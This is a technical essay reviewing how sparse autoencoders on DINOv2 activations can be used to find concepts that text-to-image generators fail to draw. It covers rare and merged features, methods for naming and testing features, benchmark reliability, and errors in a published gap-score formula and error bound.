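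With five of 32,000 features active at a time, an average feature is active on one list in 6,400, or about 52,000 times per pass. A concept that covers ten patches in each of 100 photographs appears only 1,000 times per pass, or about three times per million lists. The bound $p\,a^2$ from the previous section implies that a feature for such a concept would reduce the error very little.

When the dictionary has no feature for a concept, the encoder still picks five features for a patch that contains it. The most similar features capture some of the concept, and the rest is lost as reconstruction error. A generator that never produces the concept might then show a small gap in a feature for something else, or no visible gap.

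A theory published in October 2026 makes this more precise. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation is the sum of a few "atoms", each with its own direction, and ask what a dictionary will learn if it is too small to hold all of them. Number the atoms from most to least prevalent, and let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in which atom $i$ is active. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data, a dictionary of $m$ features recovers atom $i$ whenever

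$$p_i \ \ge\ C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

for some constant $C$ that doesn't depend on $m$. So an atom is safe if it is common compared with everything too rare to fit in the dictionary. Suppose prevalence falls as $1/i^2$. The sum on the right is then about $1/m$, and the condition becomes $i \le \sqrt{m/C}$. Going from 512 features to 131,072 makes the dictionary 256 times larger but extends the guaranteed part of the list only 16 times. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

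To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of those two sizes and seven in between on 90 million texts, as represented by two embedding models (networks that turn a text into a single vector). About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger one, and more common features were more likely to persist. Larger dictionaries kept the broad features and added narrower ones. The largest, for example, had separate features for food, potatoes and hash browns.

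Small dictionaries also merge concepts. One feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary responded to both mathematical transforms and the Transformers franchise, while the largest dictionary had separate features for them. Merging could easily hide a concept that the generator fails to draw. If a feature for "small thing hanging from a branch" gets 90% of its activity from lanterns and 10% from feeders, a generator that draws lanterns perfectly but never draws feeders would lower that feature's average by only 10%.

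The features a dictionary learns depend on its training data as well as its size. When Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of equal size on different text collections, between 26% and 59% of the features matched. If images behave similarly, a dictionary trained on web images could differ from the ImageNet one in roughly half its features. But all these experiments used text, and researchers disagree about whether DINOv2's activations are sums of atoms.

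The theorem also requires the number of active features to suit the data. Peng and colleagues used 32 to 128 for whole texts. A single image patch contains less, so five may often be enough. But with only five, a crowded patch would lose its weakest concepts.

An SAE can also miss rare concepts when it has enough features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. The most common direction was active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three per million, like the ImageNet concept in the example above. Each SAE had 3,200 features, enough for every direction. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the directions, and three other designs recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. When every direction was equally frequent, TopK recovered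 99.9%, so its earlier failures were due to the uneven frequencies.

This doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues' theorem, which covers only dictionaries whose error is close to the lowest possible. These SAEs explained just 71% of the variance. A dictionary that met the theorem's condition should recover everything here, because with 3,200 features for 3,200 atoms the sum on the right is zero. Training can stop well short of the best dictionary and leave out rare concepts.

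Rare features also seem to be the ones that change with the random seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a language model, and counted how often each feature reappeared. Features that reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs were active on 0.18% of words and word fragments, against 0.44% for those that reappeared in at least 95%. Removing the unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. This result is less reassuring for someone looking for rare concepts than for someone who wants a faithful summary of the model.

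In the same experiment, the unstable features as a group covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided that region differently. A rare concept may therefore be present in the dictionary each time but spread over different features, in which case comparing groups of neighbouring features would be safer than comparing single ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable dictionaries by pooling features from several runs and keeping those that reappeared most often. This could make diagnosis worse, because it would tend to discard the rarer features.

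To find rare concepts, it would make sense to use a larger dictionary and train it on images like the reference set, which here means web images instead of ImageNet. Looking at the reference patches it reconstructs worst would also help, because they show where it lacks features. The comparison set has to grow too. Its 10,000 real images give 2.6 million lists, so a concept that appears three times per million would be on about eight of them, perhaps all from one image. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 images may not capture the rarest concepts.

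### Concepts of the wrong shape

A common concept can also fail to get a clean feature. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that each SAE design works best for concepts laid out in a particular way. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. In a TopK SAE, features compete, which allows more flexible boundaries, but a concept still needs its own range of directions. TopK also gives every input the same number of active features, as if all concepts were equally complex.

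They tested the last point on artificial data with five clusters, each representing a concept. The clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs used more features for the more complex clusters, and this mostly worked.

Bohacek and colleagues use a TopK SAE with $k = 5$. The archetypal constraint doesn't change that, because it restricts only the dictionary, not the encoder. The SAE would only roughly approximate a concept that varies in many ways, as the pose of a hand might, using different features in different images. If a generator drew that concept too rarely, the shortage could appear as small drops in many features, none large enough to stand out.

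Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE, which activates features according to how close the input is to a set of learned points and lets the number of active features vary. On DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet classes, with 200 features per SAE, SpaDE's best features matched the classes more cleanly than those of any other design, and perfectly for a few classes such as French horns and gas pumps. This is one of the few results here from the encoder in question, but the experiment is small. The analysis also treats concepts as mutually exclusive, while web images mix them. Hindupur and colleagues warn that SpaDE's features can become too specialised, and they don't claim it is the best design for every purpose.

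DINO activations may not suit any design that treats concepts as single directions. *Into the Rabbit Hull* reports that they don't match the picture of a few nearly perpendicular directions per patch. It proposes, on preliminary evidence, that each patch is a blend of archetypes, which would make a concept a region of activation space. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes how a dictionary can represent a concept with a more complicated shape, through either a group of directions that together span it or a set of points spread across it. Either way, a comparison of real and generated images would use groups of features, which the instability of rare features also suggests.

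### Would random directions do as well?

Korznikov and colleagues also questioned whether training finds meaningful features at all. If it does, a trained SAE should easily beat one whose key parts are random. They compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that restricted training. The first had random feature directions that training could not change. The second had directions that could move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The third had a fixed random encoder, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

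On the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, the handicapped versions scored close to trained SAEs. The best of them scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for trained SAEs, and 0.69 against 0.72 in a test of whether a single feature could identify a concept. In a test of editing facts by changing features, the handicapped version scored slightly higher, at 0.73 against 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues argue that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

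Their main experiments used only language models, but they also made a small visual check on CLIP, comparing trained SAEs with randomly initialised ones at four layers. They looked at features active on fewer than 0.1% of inputs, the kind a search for rare concepts depends on. In two of the layers, some trained features represented clearer concepts than the random ones did. In the other two, many trained features were ambiguous.

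Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs. Their results support that reading. Trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and they did significantly better in about two thirds of the comparisons on each of the other two tests with reported significance.

The objection also matters less for an external encoder than for a generator's own activations. A DINOv2 feature has to respond to the same visible thing in real and generated pictures, but it doesn't have to be a unit that DINOv2 uses. Even a random direction could be used to show that Kandinsky doesn't generate bird feeders, if it reliably responded to them. But a random direction with a plausible label would be no evidence that Kandinsky has an internal bird feeder feature, because that is a claim about how Kandinsky works.

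A list of gaps would be more convincing with a control, such as repeating the comparison with an untrained dictionary to see whether the same concepts come out as missing. For an archetypal SAE, the plain K-means averages would be a fairer control than random directions, which would be too easy to beat because the SAE's directions start out close to real data. If the K-means averages gave the same list of gaps, the SAE training would have added little, though the gaps could still be real.

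### Reading the neurons instead

SAEs may also be unnecessary. People usually train them because a network's individual neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this view rests on misread evidence. Cammarata went back to InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had seemed almost unreadable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

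*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from November, tested the idea further, but only on a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in the model, and a judge model used these to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest.

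If DINOv2's neurons were equally readable, a researcher could compare their average activity in real and generated images without training a sparse autoencoder or choosing its sparsity. The only random seed that mattered would be the one DINOv2's developers used. But the image networks in Cammarata's argument are classifiers trained with labels, and DINOv2 was trained without labels, so its neurons may not be as readable, though checking a sample of them would be easy.

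Readable neurons would not solve the problem of rare concepts either. When Cammarata trained smaller versions of the improved InceptionV1, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car. A researcher can enlarge a dictionary but can't add neurons to DINOv2 without training a new model. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons have several functions, such as one that responds to Colorado and, more rarely, to tornadoes. If a neuron in DINOv2 combined lanterns and feeders in this way, its average activation would barely change when the feeders disappeared.

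## Naming the features and testing the names

The claim that Kandinsky doesn't draw bird feeders depends on someone's judgement that a numbered feature stands for bird feeders. If the name is wrong, the diagnosis can be false even when the measured gap is real.

### From images to a name

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly, with a heatmap showing where in each image it is active. Bohacek and colleagues named their example features by hand this way, but nobody could do this carefully for all 32,000. The top images also show only a feature's strongest responses, so someone looking at them would miss that a feeder feature also responds, more weakly, to lanterns.

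If the SAE reads CLIP's activations, a program can name the features. Since CLIP encodes text as well as images, the program can encode a long list of words and give each feature the word whose vector is closest to the feature's direction. *LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) attaches word labels to the features of a CLIP SAE in a tool for comparing image collections. The closest word may still describe the feature poorly, because one word is always closest even when none on the list fits. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so its features can't be named directly in this way.

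The more common approach now is to have a vision-language model (which takes in pictures and answers in text) describe the images that activate a feature most, as Shabalin and colleagues did on Flux. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, gives GPT-5.5 the top 25 images for a feature and asks what they have in common.

Bohacek and colleagues tried this with an earlier model, GPT-4o. In one example, the picture showed a ring against a wooden background, and the feature was active on the wood. When they gave GPT-4o the picture and a copy with the heatmap laid over it, the model described the ring. A longer explanation of the heatmap didn't help, and neither did including the code that drew it or leaving out the plain picture. GPT-4o named the wood texture only when they masked everything except the active region. Masking also worked for a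 range of other features. The trial was qualitative, with one model and no correct answers to score against.

Generators draw wood backgrounds too often, and the wrong name would have turned that finding into a false claim about rings.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, found the same error on a larger scale. They trained SAEs on the vision encoders inside two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3, and used each model to name each feature from its top five images. They also tried naming features without example images. They gave the encoder a blank white picture, added one feature's direction to its activations at every position, and prompted the language model to describe the picture.

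They then looked at the 300 features for which the two methods' names differed most in how well they fitted the active regions. When the top images carried heatmaps, over 40% of these features got the name of an animal although the blank-picture method had given the name of a background, such as branches. With masks, the figure was 6–8%. The rate across the whole dictionary is probably lower, since they picked these features for their disagreement. The blank-picture method requires an encoder connected to a language model, so masking is the simpler safeguard for an SAE on DINOv2 alone.

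### Predicting activity from the name

If a feature's name is right, someone who knows only the name should be able to predict when the feature will be active. In one of several tests of this, Ferrando and colleagues used a segmentation model to mark the part of each picture that fitted the name, then compared it with the part where the feature was active. The overlap (shared area over total area) averaged only about 0.2, whichever method they used to name the features.

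Another test measured whether each feature was more active on pictures that Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated from the feature's name than on random photographs. For names based on top images, the feature was more active on the generated picture 72–79% of the time, where chance is 50%. Combining the top images with the added feature direction raised this to 79–84%.

This second test has two weaknesses that are hard to fix. The first is that a wrong name can pass. One misnamed feature responded to branches, but its name described a bird perched on a branch. A picture generated from that name contains a branch, so the feature is active and the name passes. The second is that the test relies on an image generator. If Stable Diffusion couldn't draw a bird feeder, the correct name "bird feeder" would fail. The test is therefore least reliable for the under-represented concepts that a diagnosis is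 meant to find.

Ferrando and colleagues kept only names that reached modest thresholds on both tests, which left about 5,000 of 7,690 live features in one SAE with a name. The remaining third would have no usable name, so a gap in one of those features would be hard to report.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted a test from language models. They cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a model caption every square. A language model then read the captions and activations for five images that strongly activated a feature and proposed a name for it. Using that name, the language model predicted the feature's activations in ten other images, five more that strongly activated it and five chosen at random. The name's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

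To see whether the score reflects human judgement, they asked 16 people to do the same for two features, "branches" and "water". On the 14 images where the feature was active, the model's scores correlated with the people's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The two probably agree, but the study is too small to show how closely.

Across 27 combinations of SAE design, encoder and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though every SAE explained at least 89% of the variance. The scores correlated little with the other measures of interpretability. Some of the low scores may be due to the captions, which leave out visual detail.

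These tests leave out the middle of a feature's activation range. They use images that activate the feature strongly, images made to do so, or random ones. A feature that responds strongly to feeders and weakly to lanterns could pass them all.

### Matching features to labelled concepts

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) start from concepts that people have already labelled. They use CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes such as "striped breast", and COCO, which has 80 labelled kinds of object. They count a feature as on for a photograph if its activation is above zero, however weak, and off otherwise.

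For one feature and one concept, let precision $P$ be the share of the feature's photographs that contain the concept, and recall $R$ the share of the concept's photographs on which the feature is on. The match is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A concept may be split across several features, so Klotz and colleagues also match each concept to a small group of features. They pick the best-matching feature, set aside the photographs it covers, and add the feature that best matches the rest. They repeat this until another feature would not improve the group's match or the group reaches a maximum size, usually three.

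As a made-up example, take six photographs, of which numbers 1 to 5 contain a bird feeder.

| Feature | On for photographs | $F_1$ with "bird feeder" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 0.50 |
| C | 1, 2 | 0.57 |

Choosing the two features that match best individually would give A and C, but C adds nothing to A. Klotz and colleagues' procedure picks A, sets aside photographs 1 to 3, and then picks B because it covers the remaining two. Together, A and B are on for all six photographs, and the match rises to 0.91.

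Groups of features matched the labels better than single features did, on both datasets and for all four SAE designs. But the groups did considerably worse than classifiers trained on the encoder's activations with the labels. The encoder's activations therefore contain information about these concepts that the SAE's features don't separate cleanly.

A good match can still be misleading. One feature matched COCO's "sports ball", but its four most activating images were all tennis scenes, one of them with no ball. Photographs of balls tend to show sport, so we can't tell from the labels alone whether the feature responds to the ball or the sport.

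### Changing one thing in the picture

Klotz and colleagues therefore built pairs of images that differ in a single concept. For synCUB, the image generator Flux2 edited photographs of birds, for example turning a solid breast into a spotted one while keeping the bird, its pose and the background. For synCOCO, it removed an object from a scene. The researchers did not add objects because doing so often made scenes unrealistic.

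Many edits failed, so a classifier flagged doubtful pairs for people to inspect. For synCOCO, people inspected every pair that went into the final set. This left 2,933 synCUB pairs covering 43 attributes, and 2,534 synCOCO pairs (out of 9,000 generated) covering 79 kinds of object. In a blind recheck, people rejected about 11% of a sample of synCUB pairs that the classifier had passed, so synCUB still contains some bad edits.

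The test takes the group of features matched to the concept that the edit adds, $I_{\text{add}}$, and the group matched to the one it removes, $I_{\text{rem}}$. A group counts as on if any of its features is on. With $z$ for the original image and $\hat z$ for the edited one, both recorded as 0 or 1, the change in each group is

$$\delta = \max_{i \in I} \hat z_i - \max_{i \in I} z_i$$

This is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if it stays the same. Averaging over all pairs gives $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$, and the Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score is

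$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose that in 100 pairs the group for the added attribute switches on 60 times and off 5 times, while the group for the removed attribute switches on 5 times and off 45 times. The score is $0.55 - (-0.40) = 0.95$. The maximum is 2 for synCUB and 1 for synCOCO, because synCOCO has no additions.

TAPAScore doesn't check whether the edit also affects features for other concepts, so Klotz and colleagues measured that separately. Groups matched to attributes that the edit should have left alone changed state in 21% of cases on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO. Klotz and colleagues describe these rates as low, but they are not negligible for a diagnosis. Bad edits probably account for some of the changes.

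They also tested the measures on an untrained SAE and on random activations. TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for both, and the matching score clearly dropped. Three established measures failed this check on at least one dataset, and one rated the untrained SAE above the trained ones.

### How many features to use

Klotz and colleagues trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features and found that moderate sizes gave the best balance between the two scores. TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for the bird photographs show why one score isn't enough. They matched the labels better as they grew to 2,048 features, but their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries had features that correlated with the labelled attributes but didn't respond when an edit changed those attributes.

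On COCO with CLIP, matching levelled off around 512 to 1,024 features, and TAPAScore then declined for three of the four designs. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns several nested dictionaries at once and did best with 2,048 features. With DINOv2 the declines were milder, and on the bird photographs the Matryoshka SAE did best at the largest sizes. In a separate experiment with 1,024 features, 16 or 32 active features per image worked best.

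Bohacek and colleagues' dictionary of 32,000 features may still be a suitable size, because they trained it on billions of patch activations from ImageNet, while Klotz and colleagues used one activation list per image from much smaller datasets. On the bird photographs, two of the designs got worse at reconstruction as the dictionary grew, which suggests that there was too little data for so many features. A smaller dictionary would also lose more of the rare concepts. The result is a better reason to test the names in a large dictionary with edited images than to shrink the dictionary. For a feeder feature, this would mean removing the feeder from a few dozen photographs and checking that the feature switches off while the features for string and leaves stay on.

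### Can the benchmarks be trusted?

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs trained on language models. The audit doesn't cover vision, so its results matter here mainly as a warning about how a plausible score can be wrong.

Chanin tested six evaluations by rerunning them on the same SAE, tracking their scores as SAEs trained, and, where possible, comparing the scores with the truth on artificial data built from 16,384 known features. Two evaluations failed badly. Both remove the features most associated with a concept and measure the effect on classifiers. At some settings, their scores fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. The score of one of them also varied by 23% between reruns at one setting.

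The other evaluations were noisier than researchers had assumed, and most couldn't distinguish similar SAEs. Only seven of 34 scores differed between variants of one design by clearly more than the noise, and four of those seven only measured reconstruction. The most reliable evaluation that Chanin tested used 113 datasets, while an older version used five.

The score for automatically written names varied little across reruns (mean 0.839, standard deviation 0.004). But it may still be consistently wrong, because Chanin's artificial features don't stand for anything a person could name, which left no correct names to check it against. For vision, Klotz and colleagues' labelled concepts and edited images come closest to such a check, but they cover only birds and everyday objects.

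### Three errors and the false diagnoses they cause

A feature's name can be wrong in ways that a list of gaps won't show. Researchers have measured how often concepts split over several features in images, but they have measured mainly in text how often features are narrower than their names. Nobody seems to have measured whether an SAE feature for an object depends on photographic texture.

A feature can be narrower than its name. Suppose the feature called "bird feeder" is active only when a bird is sitting on the feeder. A generator that draws plenty of feeders but never puts birds on them would then appear to draw no feeders.

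A common cause is absorption, in which a general feature does not activate on part of its concept because a more specific feature covers that part. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption using a parent concept and a child concept, such as dogs and poodles. If the "dog" feature does not activate on poodles, a generator that draws more poodles and fewer other dogs will seem to draw fewer dogs overall.

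The usual test for absorption, described in *Tree SAE* (2026), uses text. It finds the features that best detect a word's first letter and counts the words on which they fail. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, rising as dictionaries get larger and sparser. An SAE with 32,000 features and only five active is large and very sparse, so absorption is a concern, although the rate for image features could be quite different. In images, Klotz and colleagues' $F_1$ score falls both when a feature misses part of its concept and when it responds to other things, so recall alone would be more useful here.

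A wrong name can also hide a gap. If the tennis feature were named "sports ball", a generator that drew tennis courts without balls would appear to draw balls normally. Klotz and colleagues also matched a feature to birds with orange upperparts, but it responded to orange plumage anywhere on the bird.

A single concept can be split over several features. Suppose one feature responds to tube-shaped bird feeders and another to tray-shaped ones, and each covers half of the feeders in the real photographs. A generator draws feeders just as often, but 90% of them are trays. The tube feature then falls to a fifth of its real level, while the tray feature rises by 80%. If only the tube feature is named "bird feeder", feeders will appear on the list of missing concepts, even though only the mix of feeder types has changed.

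Splitting can also hide a real shortage by spreading it over many features. Klotz and colleagues measured how common splitting is by matching each attribute to a group of up to 20 features. For one SAE trained on CLIP's activations for the bird photographs, half of the 312 attributes matched groups of at most five features, and very few needed more than ten. A diagnosis can guard against missing such a shortage by measuring how often any feature in the group is active.

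A feeder feature may respond partly to photographic texture. Real photographs have grain, clutter and uneven light, and generated pictures are often cleaner, so such a feature will be weaker on generated pictures even if they all contain a feeder. The diagnosis would then be a missing object when the real difference is in how the pictures look. A limit of five active features could make this worse, because features for a smooth, polished look might push the feeder feature out of the top five.

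The evidence for this error is indirect. Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, paired real photographs with pictures that recent generators made from descriptions of those photographs. A simple classifier on CLIP's activations separated the two well, with a mean average precision of 0.92. The pictures it scored as more likely to be generated tended to be cleaner, more carefully composed and more polished. So CLIP's activations differ between real and generated pictures of much the same content. Willi and colleagues didn't train SAEs, so the difference could lie entirely in style features and not affect object features. The drop in accuracy that Olson and colleagues found on paintings and cartoons is similar evidence for DINOv2, but paintings and cartoons differ from photographs far more than a modern generator's output does.

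Klotz and colleagues' image pairs come close to a direct test because each contains a real photograph and a version redrawn by Flux2. Texture could explain some of the changes they found in features for untouched attributes. But they reported only how often the features changed, not in which direction. If the features mostly switched off in the edited versions, that would support the texture explanation.

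An easy, direct test would be to have people pick pairs of real and generated pictures that both clearly show a feeder of the same kind and size, then compare the feeder feature's activation in the two. If the activation is clearly lower in the generated pictures, at least part of the measured gap is due to something other than a shortage of feeders.

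## Measuring the gap between real and generated images

After a feature's name has passed testing, the next step is to measure how much weaker the feature is in generated images than in real ones. Bohacek and colleagues do this with a gap score, δ(k), which puts all 32,000 features on a common scale. But under the formula as printed, bird feeders would get almost the same score if they vanished from the generated images as if they appeared there as often as in real ones.

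### Two images for every caption

Bohacek and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 captioned images from a re-release of LAION-5B with extra filtering for unsafe material, skipping any image whose link no longer worked. The generator produced one 512 × 512 pixel image from each caption, giving 10,000 pairs of real and generated images. DINOv2 and the SAE then encoded both images in each pair.

Using the real images' captions as prompts means the generator is asked for product shots, posters and garden birds in the same proportions as in the reference set. If the prompts came from a fantasy art forum instead, almost every household object would look suppressed simply because nobody had asked for it.

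Some differences between generators could still come from how Bohacek and colleagues ran them. They set guidance to 4.0 for Kandinsky and to 7.5 for the other three generators, and higher guidance reduces variety. They also ran PixArt at 512 pixels, although the name of the version they used refers to 1,024 pixels.

### The gap score

Write $\xi_k(x)$ for the strength of feature $k$ in image $x$. Bohacek and colleagues average it over the generated images $x'$ and over the real images $x$, subtract, and squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1:

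$$\delta(k) = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x')] - \mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x)]\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

If the two averages are equal, the score is 0.5. Bohacek and colleagues call a feature suppressed if it scores below 0.1 and exaggerated if it scores above 0.9. To get below 0.1, the generated average has to be lower than the real one by more than

$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

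This amount is the same whatever the feature's usual strength. A feature whose average falls from 3.0 to 0.5, losing five sixths of its strength, scores 0.076, and so does a feature that loses only a quarter of its strength by falling from 10 to 7.5.

Rare features fare much worse. Bohacek and colleagues mention that most scores are near zero and only a few reach values up to 10, so take 10 as a high strength. Suppose a feeder feature has strength 10 in 1% of the real images and is inactive in all the others, and the generator never draws a feeder. The real average is 0.1 and the generated average is 0, so

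$$\delta = \sigma(-0.1) \approx 0.475$$

The concept has disappeared completely, but its score looks normal. Complete disappearance counts as suppression only if the real average exceeds 2.2. At strength 10, the feature would have to be active in about 22% of the real images, and very few objects appear in that large a share of pictures on the web.

Bohacek and colleagues prove that ranking features by δ gives the same order as ranking them by the difference in averages, and conclude that the score needs no calibration. The proof is correct, but the difference in averages has the same bias towards common features. A feature that always activates at strength 10 and falls from 30% of images to 25% has a difference of −0.5, so it would rank well above the vanished feeder, whose difference is −0.1.

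The average also mixes two things that a diagnosis should keep apart. As *Into the Rabbit Hull* explains, SAE codes record both how often a concept is active and to what degree. The average is the product of the two:

$$\mathbb{E}[\xi_k] = (\text{share of images where } k \text{ is active}) \times (\text{mean strength where it is active})$$

Suppose a feature is active in 10% of the real images at strength 2, and in 2% of the generated images at strength 10. Both averages are 0.2, so δ is 0.5, although the feature is five times rarer in the generated images. Bohacek and colleagues describe their method as a comparison of "concept prevalence", but it would miss this difference.

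### Pooling, temperature and rescaling

The formula also leaves open how to combine a feature's strengths across an image into a single $\xi_k(x)$. The SAE encodes each of DINOv2's 261 lists (or tokens) separately, so a feature has 261 strengths in one image. Bohacek and colleagues don't say how they combine these, and their equations treat an image as if it had only one list. *RA-SAE-DINOv2-32k*, Bohacek's description accompanying the released SAE, gives a single command for turning a picture into features, but doesn't mention how the command combines the tokens.

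The scores also depend on a temperature $T$, which usually divides the difference before the sigmoid $\sigma$ is applied. A lower temperature pushes scores away from 0.5. Bohacek and colleagues used 0.8 for their overview of all 32,000 features and 0.4 when they compared the scores with how common each concept is. The printed formula has no temperature, which is equivalent to $T = 1$.

To see how much these choices matter, suppose a feeder covers 20 of the 261 tokens at strength 10, and the generator never draws one. The table gives the share of real images that must contain a feeder for the score to drop below 0.1.

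| How the tokens are combined | Strength per image | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.8$ | $T = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest token | 10 | 22% | 18% | 9% |
| Sum of all tokens | 200 | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.77 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

With the mean, the score would stay above 0.1 even if every real image had a feeder, and hardly any feature could count as suppressed. At most five features are active on each token, so if no strength exceeds 10, the feature means for one image add up to at most 50. No more than 22 of the 32,000 features could then have a real average above 2.2. With the sum, a feature that covers the whole background would get a far larger value than one that covers a small object, so the score would be biased towards concepts that take up a lot of space.

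If the figure of 10 refers to strengths after combining the tokens, the method of combining them no longer matters, and the requirement at $T = 1$ is again 22%.

Bohacek and colleagues report that Kandinsky suppresses bird feeders. Bird feeders can't appear in 22% of a random sample of web images, and even 0.9% (about 90 images) seems high. Bohacek and colleagues also report that rare concepts tend to have larger gaps, which would be nearly impossible under the printed formula unless the researchers summed the tokens. The published scores therefore probably depend on a step missing from the formula.

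Rescaling is one possible explanation. They write that they applied the sigmoid "during normalization", and they describe zero as the neutral point of their histograms, although equal averages give δ = 0.5. This would make sense if they first divided the 32,000 differences by their overall spread, but that is a guess. It would explain how a rare concept could score below 0.1, since most features barely change and even a difference of 0.1 might stand out.

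With this kind of rescaling, a score below 0.1 would mean that a feature fell more than most others, not that it fell by a given amount. Some features would then count as suppressed even for a perfect generator, because sampling noise alone makes the differences vary. If the rescaled differences were normally distributed, about 1,260 of the 32,000 features would score below 0.1 at $T = 0.8$.

The version Bohacek and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, appears to keep the same formula and thresholds. Their code is public, and anyone who reuses it should check how it handles pooling, temperature and rescaling before relying on the 0.1 threshold.

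### The score is not a ratio of probabilities

Bohacek and colleagues also write δ in another way, as the generated set's share of a total probability:

$$\delta(k) = \frac{p_k(\mathcal{D}')}{p_k(\mathcal{D}) + p_k(\mathcal{D}')}, \qquad p_k(\mathcal{D}) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \xi_k(x)\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of real images and $\mathcal{D}'$ the set of generated ones. They present this as equal to the difference of averages inside a sigmoid, but it isn't. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $p_k(\mathcal{D}')$, with $n$ images in each set, gives

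$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\sum_{x'} \xi_k(x') - \sum_{x} \xi_k(x)\big)} = \sigma\Big(n\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x)] - \mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x')]\big)\Big)$$

The subtraction is reversed, so a suppressed feature scores above 0.5 instead of below it. The probabilities also use sums where the original formula uses averages, which adds a factor of $n$. For the feeder that vanishes from 1% of 10,000 images, the ratio gives σ(1,000), which is effectively 1. The feature scored an unremarkable 0.475 under the original formula, but would now count as maximally exaggerated.

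The sign error probably comes from physics, where low-energy states are more likely and a minus sign is used to turn energy into probability. Bohacek and colleagues call the SAE's activation an energy, but a high activation means the concept is present. The two forms agree if the minus sign is changed to a plus and the sums are replaced with averages.

Even with the correction, the result would not be an ordinary ratio of probabilities, because a concept that never appears still gets a weight of 1. The real images get a weight of $e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$ and the generated images get $e^0 = 1$, so the ratio is again $1/(1 + 1.105) \approx 0.475$. Using the actual shares of images, 1% and 0%, would give $0/(0.01 + 0) = 0$, which is what most people would expect for a concept that has disappeared.

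### How far the score can be off by chance

A different sample of 10,000 images would give slightly different scores. Bohacek and colleagues limit this error with a theorem. If $\xi_k$ always lies in a range of width $M$, and $L = M/4$, they say that the probability of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{L^2}\right)$$

Their proof uses McDiarmid's inequality. This applies to a quantity computed from many independent inputs, and it needs a limit $c_i$ on how much input $i$ can change the result on its own. The probability of an error above $\varepsilon$ is then at most $2\exp(-2\varepsilon^2 / \sum_i c_i^2)$. There are $2n$ images, and each can change δ by at most $L/n$, so

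$$\sum_i c_i^2 = 2n \cdot \frac{L^2}{n^2} = \frac{2L^2}{n}$$

and the exponent comes out as $n\varepsilon^2/L^2$. The printed exponent is twice as large, which makes the estimate look more precise than the proof allows.

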